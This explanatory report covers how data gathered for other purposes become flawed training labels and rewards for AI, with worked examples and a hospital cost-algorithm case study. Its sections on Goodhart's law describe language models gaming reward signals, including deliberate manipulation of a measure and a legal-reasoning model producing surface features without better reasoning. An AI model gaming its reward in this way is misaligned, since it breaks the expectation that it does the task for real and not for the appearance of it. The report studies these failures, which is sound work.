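# Repurposed data as a source of misspecified objectives in deployed AI

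## What does it mean to train an AI on data gathered for another purpose?

Repurposed data are records made for one purpose and later used to train or reward an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Hospitals issue bills to get paid, for example, but health systems in the United States have used an algorithm that treats a patient's expected costs as a measure of how ill the patient is. Obermeyer and colleagues found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, because less money goes to their care.

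Developers have trained AI systems on arrest records, clicks, product ratings and software tests that were first created for other purposes. Each kind of data reflects why and how people made it. A system that learns to predict arrest records or increase clicks, for example, may end up doing something other than what its builders wanted, a mismatch called objective misspecification.

### How a system learns from records

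Many of these systems use supervised learning, in which builders train a model on past cases. Each case has features, which are the facts available when the prediction is due, such as a patient's age and earlier diagnoses, and a label, which is the recorded answer. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers. Training compares its predictions with the labels, computes a penalty called the loss, and adjusts the numbers to reduce that loss. Suppose the loss is the squared error and a patient's recorded cost was $9,000. A prediction of $6,000 misses by $3,000 and a prediction of $8,000 misses by $1,000, so the second prediction has one-ninth of the loss. Because the loss measures only errors in predicting cost, the model learns to predict cost rather than illness.

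Builders then test the model on cases it has not seen. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains two of the usual measures using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.91 in a group of 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. This means that if we paired each woman who had a malignant tumour with each woman who had a benign one, the model would give the higher probability to the woman with the malignant tumour in 91% of the pairs. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The other measure, calibration, is the agreement between predicted scores and average recorded outcomes. If ADNEX is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 women with a predicted probability of 30% should turn out to have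 cancer. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If someone divided every ADNEX probability by 100, the AUROC would stay at 0.91 because the order of the women would not change, but the probabilities would be far too low to guide decisions about surgery.

AUROC and calibration both compare predictions with recorded outcomes. For a tumour that surgeons are about to remove, the recorded outcome is very nearly what the doctors want to know. A patient's bill is a less direct measure of illness, so a model that predicts costs could score very well on both measures while ranking patients by the wrong quantity.

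Developers train chatbots and other language models partly by a different method, reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, the output receives a number called the reward signal, and training makes outputs with high numbers more likely. In a video game the score can supply this signal, but nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. Developers therefore collect preference data, which are records of which output someone favoured over another, or of whether a user liked or disliked an output. They use these records to train a second model, the reward model, whose scores serve as the reward signal. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns that training can optimise for it too heavily. The reward model is itself trained by supervised learning,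 with people's choices as its labels, so errors in those labels pass into the reward. Faulty labels make a predictor's outputs wrong, but a faulty reward also steers the language model towards whatever outputs the fault happens to favour.

### Target outcomes and proxy labels

The builders of an AI system want to predict or improve a target outcome, written Y\*, but they train the system on a recorded quantity that stands in for it, called the proxy label and written Y. Social scientists have studied the gap between the two for much longer than computer scientists have, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their vocabulary to AI. A construct is an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness. Operationalising a construct means stating which observable quantities will stand for it, and how. This always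 involves assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach point out that even measuring height requires some, such as whether shoes count and whether standing height is the relevant measure for a person who uses a wheelchair.

Once those questions have answers, one can write a measured height as the true height plus an error:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

If you measure someone's height many times with a decent ruler, the errors scatter around zero and the average approaches the true height. Averaging doesn't fix heights taken from dating profiles, which people write to attract partners. Jacobs and Wallach cite research in which both men and women overstated their height on dating sites, men more often and by more. The average of a million profiles would be very precise but wrong, and the size of the error would depend on gender.

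Timing can also cause the gap. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system measured monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived within a one-month window. A claimant paid £1,000 on March 30 and again on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result, even though both payments were recorded correctly.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. It differs from reliability, which is only the degree to which similar inputs give similar results at different times. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate both with the "value-added" models that many American school districts use to rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Those scores are unreliable, since hardly anyone's teaching changes that much in a year.

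Validity takes more work to judge. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, beginning with whether the results look plausible (face validity) and whether the measure covers the whole concept and nothing else (content validity). Test scores, for example, leave out a good deal of teaching. Convergent validity requires agreement with other sound measures of the same thing, but one teacher had a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. Discriminant validity fails when a measure accidentally picks up some other concept. Predictive validity concerns whether the results forecast related facts, and hypothesis validity concerns whether they support what researchers already have reason to believe. The last aspect, consequential validity, covers what happens when people act on the numbers, for example when schools start teaching to the test. Each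 aspect is a matter of degree, and someone has to argue that a measure satisfies it.

The teacher ratings also show label bias, a systematic difference between the proxy label and the target outcome that varies by person, group or situation. *Measurement and Fairness* reports that one widely used system consistently gave lower scores to teachers in schools with more non-white pupils, poorer pupils, special education pupils and English learners. Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that the scores reflect social inequality than that better teachers avoid those schools. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) uses the term in much the same sense, for proxies that "systematically diverge" from the outcome of interest.

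Variation between groups matters a great deal because a clinic needs only the right order of patients to pick out the sickest. A label that overstated every patient's need by exactly 10% would preserve that order, but one that understates need for only some patients changes it. Objective misspecification is a broader idea that also includes labels that are accurate but incomplete. If a child welfare agency cares about both immediate danger and long-term neglect, a model that predicts only one of them has the wrong objective even if all its data is correct.

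### Why builders reuse records

Builders often train an AI on data gathered for another purpose because they have no other data to use. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes target outcomes that nobody can observe, such as all the crime that people commit, from those that could be measured if not for practical barriers, such as a detailed assessment of each patient's health needs. In both cases, large numbers of arrest records or medical bills already exist and cost the builders little.

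Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, asked fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare how they had chosen what their models should predict. In textbook accounts of measurement, a researcher defines the concept first and then collects data to fit it. The interviewees mostly started with the data, and had to "re-purpose the limited data that happens to be available." One, who was building a mathematics tutoring platform, could not easily get more test scores from school districts and did not want to add tests to a crowded school year. Another proposed to predict whether university applicants would earn a grade average above 3.0, because other teams had used that label. The researchers found their interviewees through their own professional networks, so the study shows how reuse comes about but is weak evidence of how common it is.

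Several of the participants interviewed also had fixed cut-offs for predictive performance, and one used an AUROC of 0.7 to decide whether a project should go ahead. Their standards for validity were more flexible and depended on the stakes and on how much work a better label would take. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this is because predictive performance, unlike validity, can be expressed as a single number. If so, a label that is easy to predict has an advantage over one that is more valid but harder to predict.

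Cost also matters for language models. Lambert puts the cost of collecting preference data from paid workers at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and gives about $500,000 as the price of a smaller contract. A company can record when chatbot users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, linger on a page or close the tab at almost no extra cost. Companies train on these records in some applications and only use them to compare models in others.

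### Inputs, labels and test answers

An old record can enter an AI system in three ways, and the hospital algorithm shows all of them. Past costs were an input feature, future costs were the label, and costs were also the test answers in an early evaluation.

A flawed input does limited damage when the label is sound, because training weights each feature according to its relation to the label. A model trained to predict actual illness could still make some use of a patient's old bills. When the flawed record is the label or the reward, training cannot correct the flaw, because the record defines what counts as a correct prediction or a good output. Flawed test answers do not change what a model learns, but they can hide the problem. Builders usually take test cases from the same database as the training cases, so both sets of labels err in the same direction and the model gets credit for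 reproducing the errors. This report mainly covers records used as labels or rewards, because they set the objective. It also covers test answers in cases where they kept someone from noticing the problem.

### Other faults in training data

Label bias is easy to confuse with faults that need different remedies. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to tell them apart. Builders write down the question they would ask an oracle that could answer anything about the future, then compare it with what the records contain. For staff who decide which calls to a child welfare hotline to investigate, the question might be whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year.

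One available label is whether somebody calls the hotline about the same child again within six months. People sometimes call when nothing is wrong, and some children suffer without anyone calling. If those errors were random, they would be noise, which tends to average out over enough cases. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites evidence that even unsystematic label errors can bias a trained model. But Coston and colleagues expect repeat calls to be more likely for families of colour and for poor families at the same true risk. This makes the error label bias, which more calls of the same kind would not remove.

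Removal of the child from home is another candidate label, but the agency sees this outcome only in cases it chose to investigate. Such selective labels give the builders an unrepresentative sample. A bank has the same problem if it learns about repayment only from people it lent money to. Its labels may be accurate for those borrowers, but data on the applicants it rejected would help. Full coverage does not help with label bias, because hospital bills for every patient would still measure spending rather than medical need.

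Finally, a model's features can cause problems even when its label is sound. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, a paper on the ethics of medical AI, describes a system that predicted deaths among pneumonia patients and learned to rate those with asthma as low risk. The correlation was real, but acting on it would have been dangerous. Death was the right outcome to predict, so changing the label would not have fixed the problem.

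### If every label is a proxy

There is a serious objection to treating repurposed data as a problem of its own, which is that every label is a proxy. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), a paper on data bias and the European Union's AI Act, calls measurement bias inevitable, and Coston and colleagues concede that perfect alignment between data and purpose is generally out of reach. Labels that people produce on purpose have faults as well. Chew and colleagues split the error in such a label into three parts:

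error = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

The first part, β, is the difficulty of item j. A sentence like "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" will confuse even careful readers. The second, ρ, is the consistent tendency of annotator i, who may lack expertise or favour one answer. The third, σ, is error specific to occasion t, from causes such as tiredness. When Chew and colleagues applied their model to a real set of language labels, they found evidence of all three. Only σ resembles random noise. Lambert also lists faults in preference data that developers pay for, including a bias towards long answers and flattery. Some repurposed records, however, are very good. A date of death is about as useful to a medical researcher as it is to the registrar. This leaves the question of what problems reuse itself adds.

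Two replies are plausible, though neither is evidence. The first is that a developer who commissions labels can rewrite the instructions, have two people judge the same case, or discard a bad early batch. Someone who inherits ten years of bills can do none of this, and the billing office has no reason to care whether its codes track illness. The second is that errors in an inherited record are more likely to differ between groups, because the record comes from an institution with its own incentives and its own unequal treatment of people.

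To test whether reuse itself causes problems, researchers could train one model on the repurposed record and another on purpose-made labels, using the same cases and features, and judge both against a third measurement that is closer to the target outcome than either. The two datasets would need equal budgets, because the main attraction of old records is their quantity. Reuse would matter in its own right if the model trained on the old record made larger errors, errors that varied more between groups, or errors that ordinary tests took longer to catch. It would also be evidence if someone who knew only why a record existed could predict where the label would be wrong, and for whom. If purpose-made labels turned out just as skewed, the problem would be measurement in general rather than reuse. The answer may differ between bills, arrests and thumbs-up buttons.

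## How does a record's original purpose end up in the model's objective?

Suppose three patients in a training set have identical features, and their care the following year cost $2,000, $4,000 and $12,000. A model cannot tell these patients apart, so it has to give all three the same prediction. The prediction with the smallest total squared error is their average, $6,000. The same reasoning works for any features X and any prediction p, because the expected loss splits into two parts:

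E[(Y − p)² | X] = Var(Y | X) + (E[Y | X] − p)²

E[Y | X] is the average recorded value among cases with features X, and Var(Y | X) is the spread of the records around that average. The model's prediction p doesn't affect the spread. The other part of the penalty is zero when p equals E[Y | X], so a flexible model with plenty of data converges on that average. For yes-or-no records, builders more often use log loss as the penalty, but the model converges on the same quantity, which is then the share of cases with features X that have a record.

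The builders wanted the average target outcome, E[Y\* | X]. Even a perfectly trained model therefore misses it by

E[Y | X] − E[Y\* | X] = E[Y − Y\* | X]

This expression does not depend on the number of training cases. If 20% of a group need care but only 12% have a record of needing it, an estimate of the 12% is typically off by about 3 percentage points with 100 cases and about 0.3 with 10,000. The 8-point gap between the recorded need and the actual need remains no matter how many cases the builders add.

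Those 8 points depend on how people made the record. If nobody has a record without being in need, then

P(record | X) = P(need | X) × P(record | need, X)

The builders care about the chance of need, but a model trained on bills learns to predict that chance multiplied by the chance that need leaves a record. The second factor depends on the record's original purpose. A hospital writes a bill when it has treated someone and expects payment, so this factor is lower for people who cannot pay or who live far from a clinic, and the purpose of billing becomes part of the objective. Liu and colleagues observe that cost prediction follows from institutions collecting most of their data for administration, though a machine learning researcher might attribute it to naivety.

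Records alone cannot show both how many people are in need and how often need is recorded. A record rate of 12% could mean that 12% of people are in need and all of them have records, or that 20% are in need and 60% of those have records. Telling these apart requires another source of data. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites a study that estimated actual speeding from the movement of mobile phones. The study found that, at the same rate of speeding, police wrote more tickets in some neighbourhoods than in others, which could not have been learned from the tickets alone.

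### When the errors do little harm

Random errors unrelated to a person's features make E[Y − Y\* | X] zero, so with enough records the model still converges on the right answer.

Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, work this out for linear regression, which predicts an outcome by adding up features multiplied by weights. Let β be the weights that the model would learn from the true outcome. Training on the proxy label gives instead

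(1 + γ)β + α

where α measures how the recording error varies with the features and γ measures how it varies with the true outcome. If both are zero, the model recovers β. If only γ differs from zero, every weight grows or shrinks by the same proportion, so the predictions have the wrong size but normally keep their order. When α is not zero, some features get too much weight and others too little, and the order can change. Mikhaeil and colleagues also prove that the resulting prediction error has a floor, which depends on α and γ and not on the amount of data.

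Yes-or-no records are less forgiving than this may suggest, because their errors cannot be independent of the truth. A clerk can only miss a case that exists or invent one that doesn't. Let q be the chance that a true case has a record and r the chance that a non-case has one. Then

P(record | X) = r + (q − r) × P(need | X)

As long as q is greater than r and neither depends on X, people with a higher chance of need get higher scores. The scores are still wrong as estimates of that chance, which matters when an organisation acts on everyone above a fixed score. If q is 0.9 and r is zero, a cut-off of 15% selects people whose chance of need is above 16.7%.

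None of this holds once q or r varies from person to person, and collecting more data, the usual remedy, can then backfire. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports experiments in which leaving a disadvantaged group out of the training data could serve that group better than including it, even when the label bias against it was fairly weak. Adding more features can also make predictions of the target outcome worse, as the section on arrests explains.

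### Two groups with equal need

A simple example shows how much damage can result when q varies between groups. Two groups have 1,000 members each, and 200 people (20%) in each group need help. Clinics record the need of 90% of those people in group A and 60% in group B, perhaps because fewer people in group B have a regular doctor. Clinics don't record anyone else as needing help.

| | Group A | Group B |
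|---|---|---|
| People in need | 200 | 200 |
| Chance that need leaves a record | 90% | 60% |
| People with a record | 180 | 120 |
| Model's score | 18% | 12% |
| Above the 15% cut-off? | Yes | No |

Suppose the model's only input is which group a person belongs to. It gives everyone in group A a score of 18% and everyone in group B a score of 12%. These scores are perfectly calibrated, since 18% of group A and 12% of group B have a record. If a health service offers help to everyone with a score above 15%, only group A qualifies. Half of the people in need are in group B, and they get no help.

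Better features would weaken this result but not remove it. Even a model that could work out each person's true chance of need would still multiply that chance by 0.9 in group A and by 0.6 in group B. Members of group A would then qualify with a chance of need above 16.7%, while members of group B would need one above 25%. The model would rank people correctly within each group, so calculating AUROC separately for each group would not reveal the problem either.

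Dividing the scores by 0.9 and 0.6 would fully correct them, but those two numbers are not in the data. Checking the model for fairness against the same records doesn't help. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a company that predicts job applicants' future performance reviews and then confirms that its model treats groups equally by the standard metrics. Since the company measures fairness against the reviews, the model can pass while repeating any bias that the reviewers had.

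Diabetes diagnoses are a similar case. Mikhaeil and colleagues point out that diabetics with access to healthcare are more likely to be diagnosed. In their model, uninsured people need more severe symptoms before a doctor diagnoses them, so a system trained on diagnoses would underestimate their risk. The size of that difference has to come from public health research on how common diabetes really is.

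### Decisions that shaped the record

In the two-group example, the clinics only recorded data, but often the people who make a record also make decisions that affect what happens next. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, draw a causal diagram of this, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first affects the second. X stands for the features that the model uses, and Z for what the human decision-maker knows and the model does not, such as details that a social worker heard over the phone. Both have arrows to the decision, D. An arrow from the target outcome, Y\*, to the proxy label, Y, represents measurement. In many applications D also has arrows to Y\* and Y, because a loan, a treatment or a night in jail affects what happens to people afterward.

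Guerdan and colleagues use the diagram to separate five sources of what they call target variable bias.

| Source | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | Y differs systematically from Y\* | An employer treats managers' reviews as job performance, and the managers have favourites. |
| Intervention effects | D changes the outcome | Tutoring helps weak pupils to pass, so weak pupils look safe in the records. |
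| Selective labels | The outcome is visible only after certain decisions | A court can find out whether defendants return for trial only if a judge releases them. |
| Selection bias | X or Z influenced past decisions, so some kinds of people are missing from the outcome data | Judges seldom released members of one group, so the model predicts poorly for that group. |
| Confounding | Something in Z affected both D and the outcome | Doctors gave a drug to patients who looked frail, so the drug seems to cause deaths. |

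Measurement error can occur anywhere. The other four arise only when decisions affect outcomes, which is not the case when a model estimates the nutrients in a meal. They can make a label misleading even when it measures exactly the right thing. For example, a school might tutor all of its weakest pupils, cutting the share who fail an exam from 60% to 30%, and give no tutoring to a middling group, of whom 40% fail. The exam results are accurate, but a model trained on them will rate the middling pupils as the greater risk, and a school that followed it would take tutors away from the pupils who need them most. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier work that found this pattern, in which models underestimate the risk of the people who would respond best to help.

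Correcting for past tutoring would give the school each pupil's risk of failing without help, but that may still not be what the school wants to know. Liu and colleagues discuss an American programme that scored unemployed people from 1 to 20 by how long they would probably claim benefits, and required those with high scores to attend employment services. A study found that the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. The benefits office recorded how long people claimed because it had to pay them, but running the programme also required knowing whom the services could help. Liu and colleagues add that an agency may have good moral reasons to serve the worst-off first even if others would gain more. It should then defend the choice on moral grounds rather than as efficient.

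Guerdan and colleagues divide building a predictive system into two steps. In the measurement step, builders decide how to estimate the target, Y\*, from the data they have. In the prediction step, they train a model to forecast that estimate. Builders who train directly on the proxy, Y, have also taken the measurement step, by assuming that Y and Y\* are the same. Tests on held-out cases check only the prediction step. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with the help of predictive models, and 66 of them treated the proxy as the target. Those 66 also gave the human and the model the same information and ignored any effect of decisions on outcomes.

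### Predicting a record and acting to increase it

A cost model that overestimates the needs of one unusual patient in a thousand is wrong about only that patient. But a system that searches thousands of options for the highest score will find the option whose score is far too high, so a rare error can decide the outcome every time. Recommenders that choose posts to maximise clicks work this way, and so do language models trained with a reward signal.

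Economists described this problem before computer scientists did. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A record's original purpose can end up in the model's objective for several reasons, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted into four types in 2018. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) explains these types for reward models, mostly using answer length as the example.

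- Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. The answer with the highest score owes part of its lead to luck.
- Extremal Goodhart occurs outside the range of the training data. Longer answers may have been better among those that people rated, but an answer ten times as long as any of them need not be.
- In causal Goodhart, length and quality go together because informative answers tend to be long. Padding makes an answer longer without making it more informative.
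- Adversarial Goodhart means that the model deliberately manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments too weak for this, but expected that later ones might manage it.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains regressional Goodhart as a statistical effect in which an estimate that is right on average across all options is no longer right on average for the option that looks best. In a simple case, one can calculate the resulting loss exactly.

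### Picking the best of 16 answers

Suppose a chatbot writes 16 answers to a question and shows the user the one with the highest score. The score is S = V + W, where V is the answer's value to the user and W is its pleasantness. Builders might end up with such a score if they trained a reward model on presses of a button that users press when an answer pleases them. Assume V and W are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

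If the system could see V, it would simply choose the most valuable answer. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average, which one can calculate from a formula in Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*. But the system sees only S, so the calculation takes four steps:

1. The variance of S is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.
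2. The winning score is on average 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50.
3. The share of a high score that comes from value is Cov(V, S) / Var(S) = 1/2.
4. The expected value of the chosen answer is therefore 2.50 × 1/2 = 1.25.

A random answer would have an expected value of 0, so the score is useful, but selecting by it loses about 30% of the possible gain. Gao and colleagues state the general rule behind step 3, that selection raises value and noise in proportion to their variances. If independent, normally distributed noise were the only fault, raising the score would always raise the expected value, though by less than the score rises.

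Now let pleasantness vary twice as much as value, with a standard deviation of 2, and let the two pull against each other with a correlation of −0.6. This could happen if users dislike hearing that they are wrong. The covariance of V and W is −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2, and the same steps give:

1. The variance of S is 1 + 4 − 2 × 1.2 = 2.6, so its standard deviation is 1.61.
2. The winning score is on average 1.77 × 1.61 = 2.85.
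3. The share that comes from value is (1 − 1.2) / 2.6 = −0.077.
4. The expected value of the chosen answer is 2.85 × (−0.077) = −0.22.

The winning score has risen from 2.50 to 2.85, but the user would now do better with an answer picked at random. Neither change alone would have had this effect.

| Standard deviation of W | Correlation of V and W | Average winning score | Expected value of the chosen answer |
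|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.95 | 0.79 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 2.85 | −0.22 |

Choosing from more answers amplifies the effect of the score, whether good or bad. With 1,000 answers, the expected value would rise from 1.25 to 2.29 in the top row of the table and fall from −0.22 to −0.40 in the bottom row.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse the general case. Write a for the variance of the goal, b for the variance of the error and c for their covariance. When both follow normal distributions, the goal changes with the score at a rate of

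(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

This is negative only if c is below −a, which requires the error to vary more than the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more, so they find that raising the score also raises the goal, a result they call benign. Their assumption fails in the bottom row of the table, where b is 4 and a is 1.

A careful team would catch this particular failure by rating the value of a large random sample of answers. V and S have a correlation of −0.12 across all answers, so the team would find that higher-scoring answers tend to be slightly less valuable.

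### Scores that work until someone relies on them

The harder cases are those in which the score passes such a check. Suppose that half of a chatbot's answers are good and get a score of 1, that 49% are bad and get 0, and that the remaining 1% are bad in some way that the reward model mistakes for brilliance, and get 5. Across all answers, goodness and score have a healthy correlation of 0.67. The chance that the top-scoring answer is good depends on how many answers the system picks from:

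| Answers to choose from | Chance that the chosen answer is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 6 | 93% |
| 16 | 85% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

Picking the highest-scoring answer from a handful mostly screens out ordinary bad ones, but a pool of hundreds almost certainly contains a rare bad answer that outscores the good ones and gets picked. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a similar example for reinforcement learning, in which the reward predicts acceptance well before training, yet training lowers the share of answers that people would accept. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

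*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form occurs depends largely on how common extreme errors are. Normally distributed errors are almost never extreme, and they lead only to a very weak effect. With a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, the measure would stay informative until one was selecting roughly the top one in 50 billion. If errors instead follow a power law, as city sizes do, a few dwarf the rest, and an extremely high score is probably the product of an extreme error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that the same correlation might then justify selecting the top 14% but no smaller a group. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995.

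These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption and find a case in which the goal falls to its minimum as the measure rises, and falls faster when extreme errors are rarer. The outcome therefore depends on how the error is related to the goal as well as on how common extreme errors are, and builders who use repurposed data rarely know either.

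Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and called it the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, from which they trained smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by picking the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n the gold score followed the curve

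R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (unrelated to the regression weights above). The gold score therefore peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, since independent noise of the kind in the first calculation could not have caused it.

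A more recent experiment ended in the weak form. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning on a proxy reward based on surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The model learned to produce the surface features, up to the limit on answer length, but its legal reasoning did not improve.

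*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls a reward misspecified if it does not rank outputs in the same order as the developers' true objective would. A predictor only has to put the people it is actually used on in the right order, but a reward has to do this for everything the model could write, including text unlike anything in the records.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent will bring about catastrophe if it maximises any proxy that isn't astronomically detailed. No record comes close to that level of detail, so one response is to optimise less. The paper also proves that some proxy can improve on the present state of affairs if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Gao and colleagues tried a standard restraint, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and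 found that it worked much like stopping the training early. With either method, someone has to know when to stop, which requires measuring the target outcome by some means other than the proxy.

Proxy models trained on more comparisons also reached higher gold scores and declined less. This is consistent with the claim that more data cannot close the gap between a record and its target, because this experiment had no such gap. The gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results, so Y and Y\* were the same by design, and the proxies erred only because they had learned imperfectly from a limited sample. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they left out any mismatch between labels and what people want. A reward model trained on repurposed data has both this mismatch and the error from a limited sample, and more data of the same kind reduces only the sampling error.

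## What happened when medical costs and billing codes stood in for illness?

Many American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose which patients to enrol. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* examined one of the most widely used tools at a large academic hospital that had both the scores and detailed records of what happened to the patients afterwards.

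The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration by the programme. For those above the 55th, the software prompted their primary care doctor to consider whether they might benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured.

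### Equal costs, unequal illness

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who compared the algorithm's predictions with the costs it was trained to predict would have found little sign of racial bias.

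Black patients were, however, sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. These counts come from recorded diagnoses, which have their own problems, but laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. For example, Black patients had more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score. Based on earlier research, the difference in blood sugar implied a 30% difference in death rates.

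The two results are compatible because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The gap was $1,801 per year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. Average costs alone would have hidden this, because Black patients cost more overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540 for white patients) but were also considerably sicker (1.9 chronic conditions on average against 1.2). Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

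Everyone in the study was insured, so lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, time off work and childcare, and that distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors also contribute. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. They could not determine from their own data how much each cause contributed. Any of these causes would affect the algorithm in the same way, by lowering the costs it was learning to predict.

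### How much the scores changed enrolment

To estimate the size of the disparity, the researchers simulated a programme in which Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. They replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it until no such swaps were possible. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

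A better algorithm would probably not produce a figure as high as 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which would not be available to any model in advance. It also swapped patients in only one direction, so sick White patients below the cut-off never took anyone's place. The figure is best read as a measure of how different the two groups were at the cut-off.

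Doctors helped decide who enrolled, so they could have corrected for the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each percentile of the score, at the same enrolment rates, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each percentile would have raised it to 26.9%. The doctors therefore did little to offset the label's effect, even though they had information about their patients that the algorithm did not have.

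### The same model with three labels

The comparison of costs and illness suggests that the label caused the disparity, and Obermeyer and colleagues tested this directly. They trained three new models with the same patients, features and method, and changed only what each one predicted. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They trained each model on two-thirds of the data and used the rest to see whom it placed in the top 3%.

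| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. It also reduced the group's share of all costs from 16.5% to 12.1%, so a team that judged models by how well they found expensive patients would have rejected the chronic-conditions label. But the group found with that label still accounted for nearly as much of the avoidable cost. The avoidable-cost label did better than the total-cost label on every measure in the table except total cost.

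The models differed only in their labels, so this is unusually clean evidence of the label's effect. However, it comes from one hospital, and it shows who would have qualified rather than whose health would have improved.

### The case for predicting cost

The manufacturer had reasons to choose costs. Care management is partly meant to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs plausibly have the most to gain from it. Insurers also record costs for everyone they cover, whereas health has many dimensions and no single agreed measure. The choice was standard in the industry, and non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies built similar tools. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it ranked their accuracy by how well they predicted costs, so a manufacturer that switched to predicting health would have risked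 looking worse.

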